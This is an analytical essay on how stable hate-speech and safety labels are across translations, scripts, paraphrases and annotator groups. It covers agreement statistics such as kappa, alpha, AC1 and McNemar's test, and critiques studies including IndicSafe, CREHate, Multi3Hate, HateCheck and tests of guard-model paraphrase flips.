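Most posts on most platforms are harmless, so raw agreement overstates how stable the labels are. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 English posts and their Hindi translations. It flags 20 posts in English and 20 in Hindi, but never flags both a post and its translation. The labels still agree on the 960 posts it flags in neither language, so raw agreement is 96% and the flip rate is 4%.

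Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, corrects for matches that would be expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the classifier flagged 2% of posts at random in each language, it would flag a given post in both languages with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and pass it in both with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9608, slightly more than the observed 0.96. Kappa is therefore −0.0008 ÷ 0.0392, or about −0.02. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the classifier's Hindi flags are not useful for predicting its English ones.

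Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here those are 0.04 and about 0.0392, so alpha is also about −0.02. Its main advantage is that it can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

Alpha and kappa are only approximately equal for two annotators who have labelled everything, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as mathematically equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each set of labels' own flagging rate, while alpha uses a pooled rate. If the classifier flagged 100 of 1,000 posts in English and only 20 of those 100 in Hindi, with no others flagged, kappa would be 0.31 and alpha 0.29.

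Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare, an effect known as the kappa paradox. Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one label is rare. The table applies both measures to 1,000 posts and their translations.

| Posts flagged in each language | Flagged in both | Flip rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
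| 20 | 20 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 4% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 480 | 4% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The bottom two rows have the same flip rate but very different kappas. For someone looking for rare hate speech, the low kappa of the classifier that flags rarely is more useful than its AC1 of 0.96, because its two sets of flags have nothing in common. The count of shared flags, 0 out of 40 flagged posts, shows this more clearly than either statistic. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a related warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that switching from kappa to AC1 changes what is being estimated rather than repairing the estimate.

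A low kappa can come from a rare label, a real difference in standards, or both, and reading the items on which labellers disagree can help show which. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a paper on medical language models, two raters agreed on 82.8% of harm flags but had a kappa of only 0.22. The same rater flagged harm in nearly all the disagreements, and nearly all involved garbled or evasive Hausa answers to medical emergencies. That rater considered an answer's consequences, so failing to give urgent guidance to someone who needed it counted as harm, while the other looked for harm in the content of the answer. The low kappa reflected a gap in the labelling rules that the raw percentage obscured.

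Automated judges can also show high overlap but low alpha, as Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*.

### Which way the labels flip

Neither the flip rate nor kappa shows whether a rewording makes a classifier more lenient or more severe. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 harmful Hindi texts in both their usual script and romanized form, missing 80 only in romanized form and 30 only in the usual script. The flip rate is 11% (110 of 1,000), but the classifier catches 50 fewer texts in romanized form, a net loss of 5 percentage points.

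McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It uses only the texts whose labels flipped, and its starting assumption is that flips in either direction are equally likely. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic, including a standard correction for small counts, is

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the statistic is 49² ÷ 110, or about 21.8. Under the starting assumption, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 21.8 about three times in a million. The binomial test in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* works on the same principle, like checking how likely a fair coin is to land heads 80 times in 110 tosses.

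If the flips had split 55 to 55, the flip rate would still be 11%, but the statistic would be close to zero. The flips could all be repeat disagreement, or the rewording could have had real effects that cancelled out, as when a translator softens some insults and coarsens others. McNemar's test can't distinguish these cases, so a balanced result is not evidence that labels are stable.

A significant result is also easy to overinterpret. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models label Urdu posts and their English translations as hateful, offensive or normal. Because there were three labels, they used the Stuart–Maxwell test, an extension of McNemar's test, and found a significant shift in the mix of labels for every model. They conclude from their tests that random label noise cannot explain the instability they found.

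This claim is too strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, changed 15.9% of its labels. The test makes it unlikely that all of those changes were symmetrical noise, but does not show how many were. The English control dataset does not show this either, because its rate of change was 0.0% by construction.

In the same paper, Kara-Isitt and colleagues checked how much the choice of translator affects the labels. They ran 125 of the texts through two outside translation systems, Google Translate and NLLB-200, and had three of the models label the results. The two translations of a post, both in English, received different labels 13.6% to 23.2% of the time, depending on the model. On the same 125 texts, the flip rate between the Urdu original and an English translation ranged from 9.6% to 24.8%, depending on the model and translator. A good part of the apparent effect of language may therefore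 come from the particular translation and from repeat disagreement.

If the correct labels are known, flips can also be sorted into those from right to wrong and those from wrong to right. When She and colleagues attached Wikipedia passages to harmful requests, an average of 10.9% of verdicts flipped across five guard models (three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models), and 72% of the flips were from right to wrong. This sorting is reliable only if the change to the input keeps the correct label the same, as adding an encyclopedia passage does. It is less reliable for translations because of label drift.

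### Agreement within and between languages

Annotators often disagree with others who speak the same language, which complicates comparisons across languages. If English speakers disagree about which posts are toxic, there is little reason to expect Hindi speakers to agree with them. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) proposed a way to account for this disagreement within each language.

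They begin with a measure called cross-kappa. Like kappa, it compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but each pair of labels for an item contains one label from each group. They then divide by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal reliabilities:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(reliability of group X × reliability of group Y)

Internal reliability here is ordinary kappa among annotators in the same group. A result of 1 means annotators agree across groups as well as they do within them.

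Wong and colleagues tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion and cities | Reliability within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

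Cross-kappa is low for both awe and contentment, but for different reasons. People hardly agreed about awe even within one city, so low agreement between cities was to be expected. Each city had a fairly consistent standard for contentment, but the two standards were unrelated.

People also disagree about toxicity. Wong and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgments of online discussions. If English and Hindi annotators each have a reliability of 0.3 and the cross-kappa between them is 0.25, the normalized figure is 0.83, so language accounts for little of the disagreement. If each group had a reliability of 0.7, the same cross-kappa would give 0.36, which would suggest that the groups were applying different standards or reading materially different texts.

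*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) applies the method to toxicity labels from different groups of annotators. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating annotation at different times and with different groups. It treats much lower agreement between repetitions than within them as a sign that the labels won't generalize.

These methods were designed for cases where both groups label the same items. Translation changes the item as well as the group, so a low normalized score may reflect either the readers' different standards or the translator's wording. Bilingual annotators who label both versions could help distinguish the two. The score also requires at least two labels per text in each language, and it becomes erratic when the reliability in either language is near zero. A high score doesn't mean the labels are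 reliable. The labels for awe carried over fairly well from Mexico City to Budapest, but they were unreliable in both cities.

### What the 12.8% in IndicSafe measures

A published figure that looks like a flip rate can measure something quite different. For example, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) report in *IndicSafe* that cross-language agreement on safety was 12.8% in twelve South Asian languages. They take this to mean that identical prompts get different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes.

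The researchers wrote 500 English prompts, including 125 harmless ones, on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. Native speakers translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and eight other languages. Ten language models, among them GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and Mistral-7B, answered each of the 6,000 translations once. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 60,000 answers "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" or "ambiguous".

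The 12.8% is the share of prompts for which all twelve versions got the same label. A single different label in Odia makes a prompt inconsistent, even if the other eleven languages agree. Suppose each language independently gets a prompt's usual label with the probability in the left-hand column below. The other columns show how often every language would get it.

| Match rate per language | Two languages | Five languages | Twelve languages |
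|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 54% |
| 84.3% | 71% | 43% | 13% |

A match rate of about 84% per language is therefore enough to produce the 12.8% figure. At that rate, two languages picked at random would disagree on somewhat less than 30% of prompts, far below 90%. Adding languages to the benchmark would lower the 12.8% figure further, even if the models didn't change.

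Real labels are not independent, so 84% is only an illustration. If each inconsistent prompt had a different label in exactly one language, about 93% of individual labels would match the prompt's usual label. If the differing labels were concentrated on difficult prompts, the rate would be below 84%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a "cross-language consistency" score, from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. They describe it only as a measure of how stable a model's safety judgment is across translations, but scores this high must count partial agreement.

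A more basic problem for anyone interested in label copying is that the judge labelled a different answer in each of the twelve languages, not translations of one text. The paper's opening example is the prompt "Are Brahmins superior to other castes?", which it describes as "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Those labels apply to the models' replies, not to the prompt. If a model gave a bigoted answer in Hindi and a reasonable one in Telugu, different labels would be correct.

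The answers could also vary for reasons unrelated to language. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so the same prompt in the same language might get a different answer the second time. Each model answered each version only once, so this variation can't be measured from the data. Answers were also limited to 200 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, and the judge marked at least one Kannada answer "ambiguous" partly because it was incomplete. Answers in languages that need more tokens per word would reach the limit sooner.

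The four labels also measure things other than safety. The judge's instructions define "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, yet "refusal" is a separate label. In the paper's examples, "safe" is the label for an answer that calls burning down a house dangerous and discourages it, while "refusal" is the label for an answer that declines to teach shoplifting. A factually incorrect answer counts as "unsafe", so a model that got the capital of Kerala wrong in Odia would be rated less safe in Odia.

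Pattnayak and Chowdhuri audited their judge, GPT-4o, by having eighteen bilingual annotators label 3,000 of the answers. The annotators' average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Agreement among the annotators was similar, at 0.67. For the mix of labels in the full dataset, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to raw agreement of about 76%.

They also checked the judge's labels on 400 answers and found that it had labeled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If a judge made errors independently at that rate, it would label all twelve versions of a prompt correctly only 22% of the time. Exact agreement could therefore fall to roughly 22% even if a model's answers deserved the same label in every language. Errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would make the effect smaller, but a kappa of 0.64 is still far too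 low for a measure that requires all twelve labels to match.

To measure how much of the variation comes from the judge, one would hold the answer fixed and change only its language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, did something close to this using the same judge, GPT-4o, but different safety criteria. They machine-translated models' answers from lower-resource languages such as Igbo and Swahili into English, then compared the harm labels before and after translation. The labels matched on 72.4% to 94.7% of answers. The rest count as label flips in this report, though they reflect both translation errors and the judge's own inconsistency.

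*IndicSafe* is better evidence about chatbots than about labels. Some of its differences between languages are too large to attribute to a judge that errs 12% of the time. Mistral-7B, for instance, refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi but 24.0% of the same prompts in Odia. Among prompts that were harmful in English, only 63.3% got a harmful label in most cases across the other languages. The models evidently did treat the same question differently in different languages, but the 12.8% figure doesn't measure how often.

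## Whether people give the same label in another language

When people label an English text one way and its Hindi translation another, both the language and the reader have usually changed. An experiment can keep the reader the same by having bilingual annotators label a text in both of their languages, or keep the wording the same by having people in several countries label one English text. Researchers have tried both designs, and each showed a great deal of disagreement that neither language nor culture explains.

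### The same readers in English and German

For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 people who spoke German as their first language and English as their second. Each person labelled 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, 48 in English and 48 in German. The researchers wanted people's own judgments (descriptive labelling), so they gave them only a one-sentence definition and an example of each label. At least two weeks later, the same people labelled the same texts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other.

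The researchers also included four clear-cut examples of hate in each round to check that people were paying attention. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 labelled all eight examples as expected, and the results cover only those 22.

| Language of the two readings | Agreement with own first label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| English both times | 71.6% | 0.43 |
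| German both times | 72.9% | 0.45 |
| Different languages | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| English, then German | 77.2% | 0.54 |
| German, then English | 76.6% | 0.53 |

People changed their hate labels on 23.1% of the texts that switched language, but they also changed them on 27.7% of the texts that stayed exactly the same. Subtracting this repeat disagreement leaves an excess flip rate of −4.6 percentage points, so the experiment provides no evidence that switching language made labels less stable.

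The baseline is high. The repeat-disagreement formula predicts this rate for people who depart from their own settled view about one time in six. The only comparable figure that Abercrombie and colleagues knew of was a kappa of 0.89 for abusive language, from experts who worked under closer supervision. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their labels. The least consistent repeated only 20%, far less than coin tosses would give, which is odd for someone who passed every attention check. Majority votes were steadier, as expected with 22 voters, but still changed on 11.6% of the texts.

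These results don't rule out an effect of language, because repeat disagreement is high enough to hide one. With that baseline at 27.7%, a translation that changed people's settled answer on 10% of texts would raise the flip rate by only about 4.5 points.

The sample is also too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. In their analysis, the researchers treat "different language" as a property of half the texts, which suggests that the 72.3% and the 76.9% come from two different sets of 48. If people more or less guessed on five texts in one set, and the other set had five obvious texts in their place, that alone would make the averages differ by about five points. Eight of the 22 annotators were more consistent when the language stayed the same. Even if the other 14 were all more consistent when it changed, 22 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of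 the time. Abercrombie and colleagues also suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate an effect of the second language from other influences.

There is slightly more evidence of a problem with the German versions. Pairs of annotators agreed about equally often in both languages, on 63.4% of German items and 64.6% of English ones. But their majority votes matched the labels that came with the original English texts less often in German (68.9%) than in English (74.0%). Abercrombie and colleagues take this gap as a reason to doubt the practice of copying English labels to translations. Most of the mismatch was there in English too, though, so a builder who copied these labels would have had a bigger problem with the original annotators' standard than with the translation.

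They also wrongly conclude that people were less consistent with themselves in German, though their table shows 72.9% for German and 71.6% for English. German readers are not generally less reliable either. For HASOC 2019, a collection of Twitter and Facebook posts, *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports an overlap between annotators of 72% in English, 83% in Hindi and 96% in German. Those posts were not translations of one another, so the figures reflect the particular posts and annotators more than the languages.

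### Why a second language might soften a judgment

Abercrombie and colleagues had expected labels to be less stable when the language changed. Psychologists have found that people make different moral judgments in a second language, a pattern called the foreign-language effect. In the standard example, the footbridge dilemma, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people only by pushing one man into its path. People are more willing to endorse the push when they read the story in a foreign language. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that the unfamiliar language makes the situation feel new, so the usual emotional associations come to mind less readily.

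Similarly, the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele found that swearwords and taboo words have less emotional force for bilingual people in their second language. *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms. Emotion-Related Language Choice Revisited* reports an experiment in which bilinguals also found it easier to swear and to offend outsiders in a second language. The paper attributes this to a feeling that the usual social norms don't apply, rather than to emotional distance. However, the experiment concerned what people are willing to say, while annotators only have to read, so the result may not apply to them.

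If the effect also applies to labelling, native German speakers should find the English versions milder, and their labels should change mostly from hateful in German to not hateful in English. Agreement rates don't show which way labels changed, but the researchers published every label, so anyone could check.

*How providing public COVID-19 mitigation instructions in a foreign language* describes the findings on foreign languages and judgment as inconsistent and their mechanism as unresolved. Even so, *A survey on multi-lingual offensive language detection* lists the foreign-language effect among the major problems of labelling offensive text. It apparently cites the German-English experiment in support, although that experiment tested for the effect and didn't find it.

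### Translators who were told to preserve the abuse

The texts in the bilingual experiment had an unusual origin, which probably made their labels more stable. They came from *XHATE-999* (Glavaš, Karan and Vulić, 2020), a test set of 999 English texts translated into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. About half of the texts were abusive. The set consists of 600 comments from Wikipedia editors, 300 posts from Twitter and Facebook, and 99 reader comments on Fox News stories. Abercrombie and colleagues chose the Fox News comments because they thought the topics of the other texts would be too obscure for annotators in Europe.

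Before the translation began, Glavaš and colleagues replaced texts that depended on very local knowledge or on missing context. The translators, all native speakers of the target language, first corrected a draft from Google Translate. They then compared how abusive the original and the translation felt, and adjusted the translation if there was a noticeable difference. They were explicitly instructed to prefer a less literal translation if it kept the level of abuse.

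The examples in the instructions show how much freedom translators had. Croatian has no equivalent of "scumbag", so the guidelines suggested words that mean "bastard" or "shit". For "Hildebeest", a mocking blend of "Hillary" and "wildebeest", translators were to invent a similar pun or, if they couldn't, use any ordinary insult of about the same strength. They needed this freedom because speakers of different languages differ in what they find most offensive. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study by laboratories in many countries, found that slurs and sexual words ranked near the top in most samples, but that sexual words dominated the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking lists.

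Before anyone labelled the German texts, a bilingual translator checked whether each was as abusive as the English one and changed it if it wasn't. Abercrombie and colleagues' finding of no language effect therefore applies to translations matched for abuse, and doesn't show that labels would survive unedited machine translation.

### Both versions in one sitting

Kumar and colleagues' check on the translations for PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, looks much more reassuring at first. Three annotators labelled each English text and its translation as harmful or safe, for 50 texts in each of 16 languages. They report an average alpha of only 0.46 between annotators, but 0.94 between the majority labels of the source and the translation. If half of the texts were harmful, an alpha of 0.94 means that the majority label differed for roughly 3% of the texts.

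That figure is hard to reconcile with the bilingual experiment, where the majority vote of 22 people agreed with their own earlier majority vote at a kappa of only 0.77. The texts may explain some of the difference, since PolyGuard uses chatbot prompts and replies, and a request for dangerous instructions is more likely than an insult to remain harmful in translation. But the procedure probably matters more. The PolyGuard annotators labelled both versions in the same task, which also asked them to rate translation quality. Someone who has just called the English sentence harmful and judged the translation accurate has little reason to call the translation safe.

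The 0.94 is good evidence that bilingual readers saw few translations that obviously changed the harm, but much weaker evidence that annotators given only the translation would choose the English text's label.

### The same English posts in five countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) studied how much the readers themselves matter by having people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same English posts, with no translation. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing, largely American collection, and the researchers gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each of the four countries other than the United States. Five people in each country labelled every post after reading a United Nations definition of hate speech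 and some examples, and the majority answer became that country's label.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Like the 12.8% in *IndicSafe*, this figure falls as more groups are compared. The average agreement between two countries, 78.8%, is more informative. To estimate how much disagreement to expect regardless of nationality, the researchers pooled the 25 labels for each post and repeatedly drew two random panels of five. Those panels agreed 81% of the time.

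On average, then, sorting annotators by country lowered agreement by only about two percentage points, while two random panels already disagreed on 19% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than random panels did, but Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. One post from Singapore complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. Majorities in Australia and Britain called it hateful, but the majority in Singapore did not.

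Lee and colleagues attribute the variation between countries to culture. They found that countries further apart on an index of cultural norms agreed less often (a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs). This explanation is plausible, but Singapore and South Africa also had the lowest agreement among their own annotators, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.35 against 0.46 in the United States. When annotators within a country disagree, their majority label is less predictable, which lowers agreement with every other country. The researchers also recruited through different companies (Tictag in Singapore, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States and Prolific elsewhere), so some of what looks like a Singaporean standard could be the habits of Tictag's workers.

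Two of the researchers also classified the likely reasons for disagreement in 400 posts. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. People within one country also disagree about sarcasm, though it can depend on culture.

The countries' labels matched on 80.5% of posts from the largely American collection but on only 76.2% of those the researchers had gathered in the other four countries. A test that uses American posts may therefore overstate how well labels hold across countries for the posts a moderator in Singapore sees.

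### Memes in five languages

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) changed both the language and the people labelling, as happens when a company takes an English dataset abroad. They collected 300 memes with English captions and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, keeping the same pictures. At least five native speakers in each of Germany, Mexico, India, China and the United States labelled the version in their own language.

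| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 posts, all in English | 300 memes, each in five languages |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Agreement between random panels | 81% | 79% |
| Highest pair | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (US and Germany) |
| Lowest pair | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (US and India) |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |

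The average pair of countries agreed five points less than random panels did here, compared with about two points less in CREHate. The extra three points cannot be credited to translation, because the studies differ in too many other ways. This one used memes and CREHate used posts, and the United States, India and China probably differ more in their norms than five countries that all use English officially or in daily life.

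Some disagreements depended on what readers knew. One meme's caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German panel labelled it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, crowds in Cologne committed hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a bitter argument about refugees. However good the translation is, a reader who has never heard of that night sees a harmless remark about a party.

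The panels also differed in severity. The American panel labelled 51% of the memes hateful, the Indian panel 60% and the Chinese panel 63%. The Indian and American panels disagreed on 33% of the memes, so given their totals, about 21% must have been hateful only to the Indian panel and about 12% only to the American one. Because each panel objected to memes that the other didn't, moving a classifier's threshold couldn't correct for the difference the way it could if one panel were simply stricter.

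Countries disagreed most over memes about transgender people. On average, pairs of countries agreed on 61% of these memes, while the United States and China agreed on only 42%. The memes use just three picture templates, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide.

To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed, Bui and colleagues showed the disputed memes to seven people who spoke both Hindi and English and had ties to both countries. The seven explained each disagreement in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into six themes. Four cultural themes, including social norms and sensitivity about minorities, made up 84.6% of the explanations. Ambiguity or noise in the labelling accounted for 10.3%, and language errors for 5.2%.

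The 5.2% is a poor guide to how often translation flips a label in practice. The researchers discarded captions with wordplay before translation, and two native speakers checked and corrected each machine translation. The figure therefore reflects only the errors that remained after this correction, in captions that were relatively easy to translate.

The 84.6% is probably too high. Random panels disagreed on 21% of the memes, and the American and Indian panels on 33%. If random panels are a fair baseline, nearly two thirds of the disagreements between Americans and Indians would have arisen between any two panels of five. This estimate is rough because the random panels mixed nationalities, so some of their disagreement was also cultural. Even so, it's hard to reconcile with the 10.3% attributed to ambiguity and noise. People asked to explain why two countries disagreed can usually think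 of a cultural reason, whether or not it affected the original votes.

### A fixed rule and clear-cut cases

Every dataset so far except PolyGuard's has consisted of real posts, comments or memes, with a short definition that left a lot of room for opinion. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) instead contains 36,582 short test cases written in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, each meant to be either unmistakably hateful or unmistakably non-hateful. Annotation was prescriptive, meaning that annotators applied a detailed rule rather than their own opinions. Three native speakers checked each case against an expert's label.

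| Language | Cases where the majority rejected the expert's label |
|---|---|
| Italian | 0.7% |
| Polish | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 2.4% |
| Portuguese | 4.1% |
| German | 4.2% |
| Hindi | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 7.1% |
| Dutch | 9.6% |
| Mandarin | 11.5% |
| French | 21.2% |

Across all ten languages, the majority of annotators rejected 6.7% of the labels. That is low compared with the other studies, but the French results show that giving annotators a rule doesn't guarantee agreement. The experts reviewed the disputed cases and concluded that annotators had mostly misapplied the guidelines, for instance by labelling abuse of a profession as hate speech when the rule covered only protected groups. The percentages are also less precise for comparing languages than they appear, because most cases came from templates in which only the group's name changed, so a single misunderstanding could produce dozens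 of wrong labels.

These are not flip rates, because the experts adapted the English cases freely, rewriting some until the intended label fitted. They also left out reclaimed slurs and slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Those slurs are among the cases most likely to change label in translation. Röttger and colleagues say that results in different languages are not directly comparable.

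*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English templates, and native speakers corrected the results. Three native speakers per language then labelled 16,415 of the finished cases, with a kappa of 0.85. About 5% made no sense because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. The researchers kept the 13,579 cases (83%) where all three annotators chose the template's label and found no fault in the wording.

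Training annotators together can also produce agreement across languages. For *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), English, Urdu and Spanish annotators shared one set of guidelines and discussed insults such as the Urdu word for "dog". All three groups also labelled 510 tweets in English translation, and they met regularly to resolve discrepancies. This is a sensible way to make a dataset consistent, but it makes the labels less useful as evidence of how untrained readers would label the tweets, because the meetings are meant to remove the differences that an experiment would try to measure.

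### How much is the rule and how much the easy cases

Multilingual HateCheck combined a strict rule with easy texts, and either could explain its low disagreement. Some of the other studies help to separate these two explanations.

Easy texts produce agreement even without a strict rule. The attention checks in the bilingual experiment came from the English version of HateCheck, and annotators answered them under the same loose instructions as everything else. Of the 28 people who finished, 22 gave the expected label all eight times. If errors were independent, that corresponds to about 97% correct per text. The same 22 people contradicted themselves on more than a quarter of the ordinary comments that they reread in the same language. (All eight checks were hateful, so someone who called everything hateful would also have passed.)

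*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports something similar for a German dataset. Annotators wrote 138 examples of their own, and the check of these examples showed agreement with a kappa of 0.99. The researchers attributed this to most of the examples being clearly hate speech or clearly not.

SEAHateCheck comes closest to keeping the definition of hate speech fixed while varying the texts. Besides the corrected translations, Ng and colleagues had a language model write 19,802 looser, more colloquial cases, and native speakers checked 100 of them per language. Labels matched the intended one less often for the model's cases (80% to 91%, depending on the language) than for the corrected translations (95% to 98%). Kappa fell less, from 0.85 to 0.80. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model may have failed to produce hateful text when asked to, in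 which case the annotators were right to reject the intended label.

There is less evidence about the rule. CREHate and Multi3Hate both gave annotators a definition and examples, and alphas within each country were still between 0.34 and 0.47. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had people relabel existing datasets without translating them and tried alternative definitions, but agreement remained very inconsistent. These results don't show that detailed rules fail, because a definition gives annotators much less guidance than a full set of guidelines.

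A fair test of the rule would have bilingual annotators apply detailed guidelines to ordinary posts in both languages, some weeks apart, and have a second group give their own opinions on the same posts. None of these studies did that. For now, the low disagreement in Multilingual HateCheck supports copying labels for obvious cases that a native speaker has adapted, but offers little support for doing so with the sarcastic, allusive or half-finished posts that make up much of a moderator's work.

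### Paraphrase and other scripts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns translation. The Hindi cases in Multilingual HateCheck are a partial exception, because Röttger and colleagues wrote them entirely in the Latin alphabet. A majority of annotators rejected the expert's label for 4.9% of these cases, less than the average across the ten languages, so annotators could evidently apply the rule to romanized text. But the suite doesn't include the same cases in the usual Hindi script, so this result can't show whether romanizing a sentence changes its label. SEAHateCheck leaves code-switching to future work, and its translators preferred to keep each case mostly in one language.

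None of these studies reports how the same people label a text before and after a paraphrase, or in two scripts. Abercrombie and colleagues' design would work for both with little change. Annotators would label the texts twice, two weeks apart, with half of the texts unchanged the second time and half paraphrased or in another script. Ideally, each text would be changed for some annotators and unchanged for others. Romanization might be the easiest place to start, since the words stay the same and no translator has to judge how rude they are.

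## Classifiers tested on paraphrases

A paraphrase stays in the same language and reaches the same readers, which rules out two common reasons for a label to change: translation errors and a second group of annotators with a different standard. If a classifier labels the paraphrase differently from the original, either the classifier has made an error or the paraphrase has changed the force of the text along with its wording. Tests on paraphrases are therefore better evidence about classifiers than tests on translations, but only if someone has checked that the paraphrases keep the force of the original.

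### Early tests of invariance

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that adapts ideas from software testing. In an invariance test, the tester changes a sentence in a way that shouldn't affect its label and counts how often the classifier's label changes anyway. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should shift the label in a known direction.

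The researchers ran these tests on sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. They tested classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as the research models BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping one neutral word for another, such as "the" for "our", changed 9% to 16% of labels, depending on the classifier. In a directional test, the researchers added phrases like "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, and Google's classifier scored 35% of the tweets as noticeably more positive.

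Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a similar suite for hate speech, *HateCheck*, with 3,728 short English cases. In December 2020 and January 2021 they ran it on two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the share of cases that each classifier labelled correctly.

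| Type of case | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT, first version | BERT, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred stated directly | 98.6% | 7.9% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Hate phrased as a question | 99.3% | 9.3% | 80.7% | 75.0% |
| Hate phrased as an opinion | 98.5% | 2.3% | 85.7% | 75.9% |
| Negated hate (not hateful) | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

Each row uses different sentences, so these figures are not flip rates. Still, Perspective's accuracy hardly depended on the phrasing of the hate. It was apparently reacting to keywords rather than meaning, since it also labelled 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful (last row). Those keywords remain when a sentence is rephrased or negated. SiftNinja's accuracy also varied little, because it labelled nearly everything harmless.

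### Six guard models and their flips

Pinneri and Louizos measured label flips directly in two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The guard models scored answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them with an instruction to keep their meaning and tone, and then filtered its own paraphrases.

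The researchers sorted the answers by the guard model's original score, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
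| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |

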